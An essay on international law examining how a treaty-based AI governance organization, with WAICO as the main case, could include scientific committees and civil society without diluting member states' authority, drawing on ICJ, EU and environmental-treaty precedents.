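# Expert Advice and Public Consultation in a Binding International AI Organization

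## What a binding AI organization is, and what exists so far

An intergovernmental organization is a body that states create by treaty, with states as its members and its own organs and legal personality. Examples include the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A binding AI organization would be one whose members are legally required to follow its decisions about artificial intelligence. For example, it might decide that companies in member states may not release a certain class of AI system until an outside laboratory has tested it. No organization with worldwide membership has that power today. The closest is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding treaty 29 states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its announced work is mostly cooperation between governments and help for developing countries.

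In a binding AI organization, the member states hold the votes. But the engineers who build AI systems, the scientists who test them, and the people whose jobs or court cases the systems affect know much of what the states would need to know before voting. The organization's designers therefore want to give these people a real part in the work while leaving the power to decide with the states, and these two aims can conflict.

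### The parts of an intergovernmental organization

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds only the states that consent to it. Consent usually takes two steps. A representative first signs the treaty to show that the government intends to join. The state later commits itself by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force, or starts to have legal effect, once the number of states specified in its text have ratified it.

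An organ is a body within an organization, such as a council or a secretariat, whose powers are set by the organization's treaty. For example, under the treaty text published by UNCTAD (the UN's trade and development body), the International Cocoa Organization has a Council and a Secretariat. The Council has two committees under it, one for finance and one for economics, and a Consultative Board on the World Cocoa Economy. The organization also has legal personality, so it can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name.

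Members of an organization have a legal duty to follow its binding decisions but not its recommendations, though governments may follow those anyway. Many organizations issue both. The UN General Assembly, for instance, binds member states when it divides the UN's budget among them, but most of its other resolutions are recommendations. An organization can therefore bind its members on money and internal administration while having no power to bind them on the subject it was set up to address.

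An advisory body gives findings or recommendations but does not make the final decision. Sometimes the treaty itself creates the body, so states would have to amend the treaty to abolish it. In other cases a council creates the body by vote and can normally abolish it the same way. An observer may attend meetings, and often speak, but may not vote. Consultation is a procedure for collecting the views of people outside the deciding organ before it decides. Most of those people never attend the meetings.

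Suppose an AI organization is considering a rule on safety tests. The secretariat holds a consultation, publishing a draft and inviting comments from hospitals, software firms and trade unions. A committee of scientists, acting as an advisory body, reports on whether the proposed tests would catch the danger. At the council meeting, a non-member state attending as an observer argues for a delay. The member states then vote, which is the only step that creates a legal duty, and that duty applies only to members.

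### Why an AI body would need outside knowledge

One reason a binding AI organization needs expert advice is that AI changes faster than treaties are made. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. Signing took another year, and in November 2026 China's government still described the organization as in preparation. AI companies release several generations of models in that time. Diplomats who write technical detail into a treaty at the start can expect some of it to be out of date by the end, and they need someone with current technical knowledge to tell them which parts.

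Governments also lack much of the expertise. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, observes in a commentary on WAICO that private companies, not states, do most AI development. SESEC describes the technological capabilities of most WAICO signatories as limited, so many of these states would start far behind those companies. A delegate from such a state who has to vote on a testing rule will depend on someone else to explain what the test measures. If the only people able to explain it work for the firms that the rule would restrain, their employers will have money at stake in the answer.

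The remaining reason is that some people have no seat. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch of WAICO that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and that every nation needs a seat at the table. The wider membership he proposes would help states with little AI industry of their own. But a defendant whose sentence depends partly on a risk-scoring program could still take part only through a government, which may be the one that bought the program.

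A fair reply to this is that governments exist to speak for their populations, and that an elected government has a better claim to do so than an unelected campaign group. The reply is strongest where the government is accountable at home and has no interest of its own in the outcome. But it bears on who should vote, and a council can hear from affected people, and learn things its delegates did not know, without giving them a vote.

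### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. The ministry also says WAICO upholds "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". This is a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy for how states should deal with one another, and it does not refer to asking companies or the public for their views.

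According to Magliveras's analysis of the Agreement, Article 2 gives WAICO four broad purposes, including wider access to AI and joint work on its risks, and Article 3 confines it to civilian AI. Its functions under Article 3 include matching supply with demand among members, building AI skills and capacity, encouraging open-source work, and aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO might one day produce "legally binding principles and guidelines" without a further treaty. That is conceivable, but none of the functions he lists is a power to order a member state to do something, although members do take on a duty to pay annual contributions. On present evidence, WAICO is an intergovernmental organization with a deciding organ, but calling it a binding AI organization would go too far.

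Under Article 5, the organization has only two organs, a Council of member states that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its yearly plenary session, taking geographical balance into account. It may also create subsidiary bodies, which according to SESEC include working groups, and technical experts could take part through these. The Council could set up a scientific committee whenever it wanted one. But neither Magliveras nor SESEC describes an expert body established by the Agreement itself, so the Council could also choose not to have one, or presumably dissolve it after an unwelcome report.

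Observer status is even narrower. According to SESEC, the Council may grant it to any non-member state and to intergovernmental organizations. Neither account mentions an equivalent for companies, universities or civil society groups. The Agreement does allow corporations to donate, subject to the Council's approval.

Under Article 7, the Council can make decisions only if at least two-thirds of all members attend (the quorum). Members first try to reach consensus, which means adopting a text without a formal objection. If they have exhausted every effort and still disagree, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, since two-thirds of 29 is 19.3. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, a proposal needs 14 votes, since two-thirds of 20 is 13.3. The figures for other membership sizes, assuming everyone present votes, are as follows.

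| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes for an organization of 29 members and one vote for an organization of three. Both are one vote short, because 13 out of 20 is 65 percent and one out of two is half. His figures would be right if one of the members present abstained, because bodies that count members "present and voting" usually leave out abstentions. A proposal would then pass with 13 votes out of 19, or one out of one. Further abstentions would again lower the number of votes needed. The Council's rules of procedure will have to specify how to count abstentions.

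Even by the corrected figures, a minority of members can decide, since 14 is fewer than half of 29. As membership grows, the smallest share of members that can pass a decision (with no abstentions) approaches two-thirds of two-thirds, or about 44 percent. This is tolerable for an organization that mainly runs training programmes. If the Council could bind members on how they regulate their AI companies, a government might have a duty that most members had never voted for, and it would have a strong reason to attend every meeting or to stay out of the organization altogether.

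The small numbers matter because, under Article 15, the Agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could then become in effect a bilateral arrangement. His arithmetic needs correcting, but the concern still holds, because in a three-member Council two states can meet and decide without the third, or outvote it if it attends. Those early members would also adopt the first financial regulations, judge applications from new members and choose whether to create any expert committee. Later members could reopen these choices, but they would need a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

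Dominica signed the agreement on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania followed a day later, according to *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai. That brought the total to 37. By 9 November, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry was citing 38 founding members without naming the additional state, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). SESEC's list of 37 includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, Britain or any member of the European Union.

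Ratification has been slower. The standing committee of China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said that China was the first state to do so. The Russian government accepted the Agreement in a decree published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification. The Agreement is therefore one approval short of its threshold, unless another signatory has ratified with less publicity. Until the Agreement enters into force, the "founding members" are strictly speaking signatories, and WAICO has no Council to make decisions.

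### A proposal for a stronger organization

Jianyun Huang, an international lawyer at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, argued for a much more powerful body with the same name in *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), published on Völkerrechtsblog eight days after the ceremony in Shanghai. Huang's proposed WAICO, which is distinct from the organization in the signed Agreement, would harmonize safety standards, monitor whether states comply and make binding decisions.

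Huang compares four ways of organizing international work. The first is the intergovernmental model, illustrated by the IAEA. Its treaty gives inspectors a legal basis for checking what states do, but its founding statute took many years to conclude, and differences among its members often produce deadlock. To address the delay, Huang proposes starting with a framework convention, a treaty of general principles, and adding protocols with firmer duties as agreement grows.

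Technical organizations draw their authority from expertise. Huang cites the International Civil Aviation Organization, which states must notify when they depart from a common standard, and the International Telecommunication Union, where government and industry specialists write recommendations together. Such bodies can get their standards widely adopted, but in Huang's view they cannot compel anyone to follow them. Non-governmental organizations have even less formal power. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The call gathered more than 30,000 signatures and influenced the agenda of Britain's AI Safety Summit, but it led to no regulation. The last model is the shared project, such as the physics laboratory CERN, where a council of member states sets the budget and programme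 and a scientific committee evaluates experiments.

Huang concludes that the organization should follow the intergovernmental model and borrow parts from the other three. Huang argues that only a treaty body can impose binding duties on states and check that they comply, and that giving each state an equal place in the main organ would protect poorer countries from domination by those with advanced AI industries. The organization would also have standing committees of AI safety specialists, a civil society council in which affected communities, developers and states had an equal voice, and separate bodies for sharing computing power and for evaluating the most advanced models.

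The argument for a binding legal framework is sound but incomplete. Neither a committee of scientists nor a campaign group can place a legal duty on a state that has not agreed to one, but how the parts would fit together is much less clear. Huang writes that the specialists' outputs would "carry enforcement weight" because they are part of a binding legal framework. This could mean that a committee's finding binds members at once, in which case the experts would be making the law. It could also mean that a finding binds members only after the governing council adopts it. A third possibility is that members may ignore a finding if they explain why, roughly as in civil aviation, in which case the finding itself would bind nobody.

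The same gap appears with the evaluation body. Huang would give it its own voting rules and make it accountable to the governing council, but does not say whether the council could overrule its finding that an AI model is unsafe. Huang also gives no rule for cases where the scientists and the civil society council give opposite advice. Huang writes that the challenge is to integrate the models in the right "proportions", but does not say what those proportions are. Most governments could agree to call for expert and public participation. They would be much more likely to disagree over a clause stating who prevails when the governing council and its advisers differ.

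### What binds anyone today

Today's legally binding AI rules are national or regional. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most developed, though Huang notes that it is only beginning to be phased in and applies only within the Union. China has had binding measures on generative AI services since 2023. The United States, Huang finds, has a patchwork of sector-specific rules and state laws.

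Much less exists between states. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with a wider membership than the EU, concluded a framework convention on AI in 2024. The European Commission proposed the following year that the EU join it, and included the treaty's text in *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Magliveras, writing after the July signing in Shanghai, reported that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it. The UN has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July 2026, but Magliveras notes that neither can lead to binding law. The Digital Cooperation Organization, a smaller intergovernmental body, has announced the start of negotiations on an AI treaty in a press release carried by Zawya, but the treaty will bind no state until its text is agreed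 and states ratify it.

The newest proposal comes from Britain. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Governments would need outside experts for the independent checks and the reporting of incidents. But the G20 has no founding treaty and no power to bind its members, so the compact would be a political promise unless governments later wrote it into a treaty. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a dedicated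 British AI bill, according to Business Quarter (December 2026), in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

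## What legal authority is, and what would dilute it

An international organization has legal authority when its treaty gives it the power to make decisions that bind its members. A political promise such as the Manchester Compact would not give an organization this authority. States that managed to agree on a binding AI treaty might fear that a formal role for scientists or civil society groups would dilute the organization's authority by giving part of it away. Dilution can mean several different things, and treaty drafters can prevent some of them more easily than others.

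### Where an organization's powers come from

An international organization has only the powers that its members have given it, which lawyers call attributed powers, whereas a state can make laws on almost any subject within its territory. A council with a treaty power to set safety tests for AI systems could not tax data centres, even if most members liked the idea. An organization's treaty also limits how its organs may use their powers. In 1960 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised that the assembly of a shipping organization had broken the organization's treaty in the way it elected the Maritime Safety Committee.

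Treaties rarely list every power an organization will need, so international law also recognizes implied powers. In 1949 the ICJ held that the UN has, besides its express powers, those that are "essential to the performance of its duties". It applied this test again in *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), an advisory opinion about a tribunal that the UN had created for its own staff. The UN Charter doesn't mention such a tribunal, but disputes between the UN and its employees were inevitable, and the UN's immunity kept employees from suing it in national courts. The judges thought that leaving staff without a remedy would hardly be consistent with the Charter's aim of promoting justice, and they concluded that the UN had the power to set up the tribunal.

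By the same test, an AI organization responsible for setting safety rules could almost certainly create a scientific committee, even if its treaty never mentioned one. A power to order a member state to take an AI model off the market is much harder to imply. The UN tribunal dealt with the UN's treatment of its own employees, whereas such an order would interfere with how a state regulates its companies. A government that had never agreed to this could argue that the organization could do its work through recommendations. Drafters can therefore rely on an implied power to create advisory bodies if they have to, but they should write any binding power into the treaty.

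An organ delegates one of its powers when it transfers the use of that power to another body. Suppose the treaty lets the council decide how capable an AI model must be before safety tests become compulsory. The council might let a technical committee adjust that threshold every year. The committee's power would then come from the council, which could not delegate more power than it had.

### How authority can be lost

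The most visible kind of dilution is a formal transfer, in which the treaty moves a decision from the member states to someone else. For example, a clause could make a scientific panel's finding that a model is unsafe binding on all members at once. A parliament can read such a clause beforehand and refuse to ratify the treaty.

An organization can also keep all its legal powers but fail to use them because it makes decisions late or not at all. WAICO has this weakness even without any experts, because its Council would be one member short of a quorum if ten of the 29 members were absent. Outside advice can add further delay. If a council may not vote until a scientific committee has reported, disagreement within the committee can hold up the vote, and so can a company that is slow to hand over test data.

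Drafters can deal with much of this by letting another body act if the first does not. Under the EU's rules for failing banks, the European Central Bank (ECB) normally judges whether a bank is failing. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that winds up or restructures such banks, can announce that it intends to make the judgment itself, and may do so if the ECB has not acted within three calendar days, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026). An AI treaty could likewise let the council proceed once a deadline for advice had passed.

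A third kind of loss occurs when members stop accepting the decisions. In July 2021 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that the EU's Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by ordering temporary measures about Polish courts. In October it found parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. The July ruling required everyone responsible for applying EU law in Poland to disregard measures that the EU court considered binding. In December 2025 the EU court held that Poland had broken its obligations, and by then the Polish government accepted the complaints. The EU treaties had not been amended in the meantime, so the EU court had the same legal authority throughout, but its judgment came more than four years after the first Polish ruling.

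Members may also reject a decision because too few people helped to prepare it, which complicates the case against outside participation. A reluctant government could easily ignore a testing rule that engineers consider unworkable. Keeping experts out protects the states' formal power, but it could make that power less useful by reducing compliance with the organization's decisions.

### The argument from consent

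The case against giving experts and civil society groups a formal role rests on three premises.

1. An international organization's authority comes from the consent of its member states.
2. Experts and civil society groups have no such consent behind them.
3. Giving legal effect to what they produce moves part of the decision to them.

On this view, the organization's authority is therefore diluted. The first premise is sound, since even implied powers come from a treaty that states accepted. The second is true of experts as experts, because knowing more than a government about AI does not entitle anyone to give that government orders. Marios Costa, a lecturer at City Law School in London, cites the EU courts' *Pfizer* judgment for the point that scientific standing alone cannot justify the use of public power.

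But judges and secretariat officials also have no authority of their own and act under powers that states have agreed to give them. States can consent in advance to a procedure in which a scientific committee has a set role. They can even consent to share the vote, as they did in the International Labour Organization, where delegates of employers and workers vote alongside governments. Once a ratified treaty gives a group its role, the second premise no longer holds for that role. A government might still object that it agreed to the procedure without foreseeing the result, and this objection came before the ICJ in the dispute over the UN's staff tribunal.

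The tribunal had awarded compensation to staff whose contracts the UN had ended without their agreement. In 1953 the Secretary-General asked the General Assembly for $179,420 to pay the awards in eleven cases. Some governments argued that the Assembly could refuse, because a body it had created could not bind it and because the awards would limit its express power under the Charter to approve the budget.

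The ICJ rejected both arguments by nine votes to three. After long deliberation, the Assembly had made the tribunal's judgments "final and without appeal", and this wording showed that it had meant to create a court. Its power over the budget did not let it refuse debts that the UN already owed. Nor had it delegated one of its own functions, because the Charter let it make staff regulations but not judge individual disputes. The Assembly could abolish the tribunal, amend its statute or provide for review of future judgments, but until it did so, it had to pay. It later changed the statute, according to a case note on *Effect of Awards*.

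The opinion is strong evidence that states can bind themselves through a procedure, and that doing so is an exercise of their authority. But its reach is limited. The ICJ stressed that the tribunal was a judicial body and contrasted it with the UN's Joint Appeals Board, whose task was to "consider and advise" on staff appeals. An AI safety committee would be more like the board. The awards also concerned money the UN owed its own employees, and the ICJ did not address expert bodies that tell states how to regulate an industry.

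The main lesson of the 1954 ICJ opinion for an AI treaty is that calling an evaluation body's findings "final" may oblige the council to accept them. Huang's proposal on Völkerrechtsblog leaves open whether the council could reverse such a finding or only replace the people who made it. The opinion suggests that a right of reversal has to exist before the finding is made, since the ICJ saw no ground for reviewing judgments already given when the statute provided for no review.

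Judge Bohdan Winiarski, who voted with the majority, thought in a separate opinion that an organ could refuse to carry out a legally void judgment, for instance one that exceeded the tribunal's powers, even without an appeal procedure. This creates a further problem, because any government that dislikes a finding could call it void. An AI treaty should say who decides whether an expert body has exceeded its mandate. The UN tribunal's statute gave that decision to the tribunal itself, but this arrangement is better suited to a court than to a technical committee.

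### Legal effect without the power to decide

A text's only legal effect may be that somebody has to read it and respond to it. The third premise rests on the assumption that a text with legal effect is a decision, or part of one, which excludes this possibility. The ICJ dealt with such an obligation in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (Australia v. Japan, 2014).

The international whaling convention allows a state to issue permits for killing whales for scientific research. Japan had issued such permits for JARPA II, a large programme in the Southern Ocean. The International Whaling Commission, in which the convention's member states meet, had adopted non-binding recommendations asking members to assess whether non-lethal research methods were feasible. The ICJ held that members still had to give these recommendations due regard, because they had a duty to cooperate with the Commission and its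 Scientific Committee.

The judges then looked for signs that Japan had done so. As the European Parliamentary Research Service (2014) reported, they found no evidence that Japan had seriously studied non-lethal methods when it set the number of whales to kill, or later when it kept the same targets. They also found none that it had considered killing fewer whales and doing more non-lethal sampling. They accepted that the programme involved activities that "can broadly be characterized as scientific research" (quoted in ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*). But the evidence did not show that the programme's design and implementation were reasonable for its stated aims. Japan had to revoke the permits and issue no more for that programme.

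The recommendations did not decide the case, but they made it harder for Japan to justify its permits without seriously studying non-lethal methods. Japan would have been free to reject those methods after such a study. *The ICJ Whaling Case* reports that many scientists were frustrated with deadlock in the whaling regime and welcomed the judgment. In *Science*, de la Mare and colleagues called the ICJ's approach "a model for separating scientific matters and the nonscientific agenda".

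An AI treaty could use the same technique. Suppose members may exempt a model from safety tests for research purposes, and a scientific committee recommends that they first consider testing it in isolation from the internet. A government would keep the power to grant the exemption, but it would need a record showing that it had considered isolation and had reasons for rejecting it. This would work less well than in the whaling case if the treaty did not state the duty to cooperate or if no court could hear a complaint. Australia had both a treaty standard for research permits and a court with jurisdiction over Japan. Many states would hesitate to accept such a court for AI, and without one a duty of due regard depends on other members pressing the government to justify its decision.

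### How much an organ may delegate

Some legal effects do amount to decisions, and the best-developed case law on these comes from the EU. It began with a dispute over charges for using scrap metal. In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, kept the price of imported scrap in line with the domestic price by charging steel companies that used scrap. Its executive, the High Authority, had two private-law bodies in Brussels run the scheme. Two Italian sister companies named Meroni did not pay, and in October 1956 the High Authority issued enforceable demands. The companies complained that they could not tell how the sums had been calculated. The High Authority replied that it had delegated the task and had acted through the Brussels bodies.

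Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, traces how the Community's court reached its judgment in *Meroni* (1958). The court annulled the demands because the High Authority had given too few reasons for them. It also faulted the delegation, because the High Authority had to give reasons and publish data and could not hand its powers to bodies free from those duties. More generally, the judges held that an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion to make economic policy, because this "replaces the choices of the delegator by the choices of the delegate". They reasoned that the balance of powers among the treaty's institutions protected the companies subject to them. Patrin found from the court's files that the judges had introduced this argument on their own initiative.

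In 2014 the EU court applied the limit less strictly. An EU regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an expert agency, to restrict or ban short selling, which means selling shares one does not own in the hope that their price will fall. The United Kingdom argued that this gave the agency political discretion. The court disagreed, and its press release, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), lists the conditions that persuaded it. ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or stability that had cross-border implications, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to weigh the side effects, consult the EU's board for systemic risk and notify the national authorities. It also had to review each measure at least every three months, so measures could only be temporary.

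Two other differences from the 1958 case helped ESMA. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) notes that the EU legislature had created ESMA, whereas the scrap bodies were set up under private law, and that the EU treaties now expressly allow courts to review what agencies do. ESMA could therefore issue binding measures, but it had to apply criteria that others had set, and a court could check whether it had.

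These rulings do not bind an AI organization outside the EU. The law report *Meronie & Co. v. The High Authority* (1963) classified the case under the general question of whether an international organization may delegate its powers, but the judges answered it from the text and structure of one treaty. That treaty came with a court that companies could use, and protecting companies was a large part of the reasoning in *Meroni*. A worldwide AI treaty might have no such court. The rulings would still help its drafters decide which tasks to delegate. Checking whether a model has passed a specified test resembles the executive powers that *Meroni* allows an institution to delegate. Deciding how much public risk to accept for cheaper medical research is a choice between competing interests, and a council that left it to a committee would be delegating a political decision, whatever the treaty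 called it.

### Whether an override keeps the last word

States could avoid much of this difficulty by reserving a right to override their advisers, but the scrap case is a warning against assuming that a council with a veto has given up nothing. The scrap scheme failed even though the High Authority had a veto. *Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) recalls the EU lawyer Merijn Chamon's point that the High Authority had attended the board of the scrap bodies as an observer and could veto its decisions.

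A veto may give a council little influence if another body chooses what the council votes on, a power called agenda control. Suppose most council members want companies to spend 30 days testing a model before release, and no rule yet exists. A committee proposes 55 days, and the council may only accept or reject the proposal. Members who dislike an extra day of testing as much as a missing one will accept, because 55 days is 25 more than they want and no rule is 30 fewer. The committee gets a testing period nearly twice as long as most members wanted, although only the council has voted. Letting the council amend the proposal would remove most of the committee's advantage, provided the council had staff able to write a sound amendment.

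Similarly, the EU's financial agencies draft technical standards that the European Commission, the EU's executive, then adopts. Simoncini argues that this procedure strongly limits the Commission's use of its own power. The agencies also issue non-binding guidelines, but authorities that depart from them may have to give reasons, and an agency may publish the names of those that do not comply.

The voting rule can make it even harder to reject expert advice. Suppose a council of 29 members decides by a two-thirds majority, and every member votes. If a committee's recommendation needs the council's approval, it must win 20 votes, so ten opponents can block it. If the recommendation takes effect unless the council rejects it, the opponents need 20 votes, so ten supporters can save it. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, uses a rule of the second kind for some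 applications. The council makes the final decision under both rules, but the second gives far more power to ten governments that agree with the experts.

The time available for review also matters. On 6 June 2017 the ECB declared that Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group, was failing or likely to fail. The next day the Single Resolution Board transferred the bank to its competitor Santander for one euro, and the European Commission approved the decision less than an hour later. Shareholders and creditors went to court, claiming that the Commission had rubber-stamped it. The EU's lower court, the General Court, accepted the arrangement in 2022, partly because the Commission had taken part informally while the Board was preparing its decision. It also allowed the Commission to refer to the Board's reasons instead of writing its own. Simoncini reports an objection by the legal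 scholar Filipe Brito Bastos that nobody can then tell whether the Commission used its judgment. The objection is a good one, because even if an hour may be enough for officials who have followed a case from the start, only their own reasons would show that they had judged it for themselves.

This reply to the dilution argument's critics therefore partly succeeds. The power to override preserves legal authority in the strict sense, since no decision can stand against the will of enough member states. But it does not preserve member states' influence over the result if they cannot amend a proposal, lack the votes to reject it or have no time to read it. A treaty that reserves an override should also let states amend proposals, set an attainable threshold for rejecting them and allow enough time to read them.

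The EU court has since placed more weight on the approving institution. In a 2024 appeal over Banco Popular, it held that the political and technical sides of a rescue plan are "inextricably linked", so the Commission's endorsement gives the whole plan its legal force. This view is hard to reconcile with the hope, expressed after the whaling judgment, of keeping science and politics apart, but it probably describes AI better. Whether a model that helps with a dangerous request once in a thousand attempts is "unsafe" depends on the measurement and on how much danger people will accept.

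In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union further clarified the Board's powers in a case about ABLV, a Latvian bank. The Board had endorsed the ECB's view that ABLV was failing or likely to fail, but had decided that a rescue plan was not necessary in the public interest. The bank argued that the Board had no power to take a formal decision against a plan. The court held that the Board had this power and could use it without the Commission's endorsement. Deciding against a plan takes less discretion than designing one, imposes no measures and commits no money.

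If an AI treaty copied this division, experts could close cases on their own, while states would have to approve any action. For AI models, deciding not to act may be the more dangerous decision, because a company could release a model as soon as the experts cleared it. A council that wanted to remain responsible for such releases would need a right to reopen the case before the clearance took effect.

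## How much legal force technical advice can carry

Few expert bodies can close a case on their own, as the Single Resolution Board did with ABLV. Most can only make recommendations, whose legal consequences vary widely between treaties. Advice has legal force when it legally constrains the deciding organ, which may have to wait for the advice, answer it or find enough votes to reject it. Four existing arrangements show the range.

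| Effect of the advice | Example | If the deciding organ does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The organ may ignore it | Scientific Advisory Board on chemical weapons | Nothing follows |
| The organ needs it before deciding | Stockholm Convention's review committee on pollutants | The list of restricted chemicals stays as it is |
| It calls on an authority to consider acting | EU AI Act's scientific panel | The AI model stays on the market |
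| It takes effect unless the organ rejects it | International Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission | The mining plan counts as approved, normally after 60 days |

The last column matters a great deal because councils of states often fail to act. Scientists who want a pollutant banned need governments to agree, whereas a recommended mining plan goes ahead unless the governments that dislike it organize in time to block it, and they may be too divided to do so.

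### Advice that states may ignore

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production and use of chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees it. The convention provides for a Scientific Advisory Board. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* quotes Article VIII, under which the Board helps "to render specialized advice in areas of science and technology" to the member states and their organs. The 25-member Board enables the organization's head, the Director-General, to give this advice, and doesn't address the states itself (OPCW, 2018).

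The Director-General also appoints the members, after consulting the states. According to the treaty text on acts.co.za, they serve "in their individual capacity", as experts rather than government delegates. Much of their work is answering the Director-General's questions. The reports listed on the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* page include replies on which riot control agents states must declare and how to store chemical samples.

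These clauses do not oblige member states to ask for the Board's view, wait for it or reply to it. The nearest thing to a duty is that the conferences that review the convention every five years should "take into account any relevant scientific and technological developments". States could do that using their own scientists' account of the developments instead of the Board's.

An AI organization could set up a board like this with little argument, because governments would remain free to ignore its advice. The board could also work quickly, since no vote would depend on its report. But if it reported that a new model helps amateurs design a pathogen, a council could receive the report without acting on it. A Director-General who preferred to avoid the subject might never ask the board about it.

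### Advice that must come before a decision

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down slowly and travel long distances. It applies to a chemical once the member states, meeting as the Conference of the Parties, add it to one of the treaty's annexes. Before they can do so, a committee of government-designated experts must review the proposal, following the steps in Article 8 (Centre for International Law, *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, 2001).

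1. A member state proposes a chemical, and the secretariat checks that the proposal contains the required information.
2. The committee applies the treaty's screening criteria.
3. If the chemical meets them, the committee drafts a risk profile, collects technical comments from states and observers, and decides whether the likely harm justifies global action.
4. If it does, the committee analyses possible control measures and recommends whether the Conference should consider listing the chemical.

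The Conference must then decide "in a precautionary manner" and take "due account of the recommendations of the Committee, including any scientific uncertainty". Under this wording, governments must consider the recommendation but may reject it.

The committee has more power over what reaches the Conference. If it finds that a chemical doesn't meet the criteria, it sets the proposal aside. A state can ask it to reconsider. If the committee refuses again, the state can challenge the decision before the Conference, which may order the proposal to proceed. States can therefore overrule their experts whether they support or reject a proposal. But states cannot skip the analysis, because a proposal that the Conference revives goes back to the committee for the next step.

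Neither body needs unanimity. If the committee cannot reach consensus, it can recommend a listing by a two-thirds vote. Bloomberg Law's *U.N. POPs Review Panel Votes to Recommend Ban on Endosulfan* (2010) reports that it voted that year to recommend banning the insecticide endosulfan over India's objections. The Conference can list a chemical by a vote of three-quarters of the parties present and voting. It first listed one by vote in 2015, when India opposed listing pentachlorophenol, a pesticide used to preserve wood. The Guardian Nigeria's *Toxic pesticide globally banned after UN negotiations* reports that India rejected the findings of a committee in which it had taken part, that Switzerland called for the vote, and that 94 countries voted for a ban. Under the three-quarters rule, 94 votes are enough if no more than 31 parties vote against. PAN International's *Decisions taken at the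 2015 Conference of the Parties* reports that the listing still allowed the chemical's use on utility poles and their crossarms.

A state that loses such a vote can opt out by notifying the UN within a year that it cannot accept the new listing. A state can also declare, when it joins the convention, that no listing will bind it until it ratifies that listing separately. These opt-outs make majority voting easier to accept, but they would cause more trouble in an AI treaty, because a company could move the training of a restricted model to a state that had opted out.

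States can also weaken the committee's advice without rejecting it. At the Conference in Geneva in April and May 2025, they agreed to eliminate the pesticide chlorpyrifos but attached a long list of temporary exemptions. They did much the same with a group of industrial chemicals used in plastics. The committee had not considered many of the requested exemptions necessary, and one delegate complained that the requests "bypassed rigorous review", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). At the same meeting, states reopened a listing for the first time, to let aircraft makers keep using UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight. The Bulletin describes never overturning the expert body's recommendations as a point of pride for the convention. That record is a real achievement, but counting accepted recommendations would not show how much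 the exemptions weakened them.

### The same kind of advice under a consensus rule

The Rotterdam Convention also has an expert committee that recommends hazardous chemicals for listing. Its listings do much less than those of the Stockholm Convention. They require governments to exchange information about a chemical so that a country can decide whether to allow imports, but they don't ban anything. According to the Rotterdam Convention's *Amendments* page, even these weaker listings require consensus, so a single state can block one.

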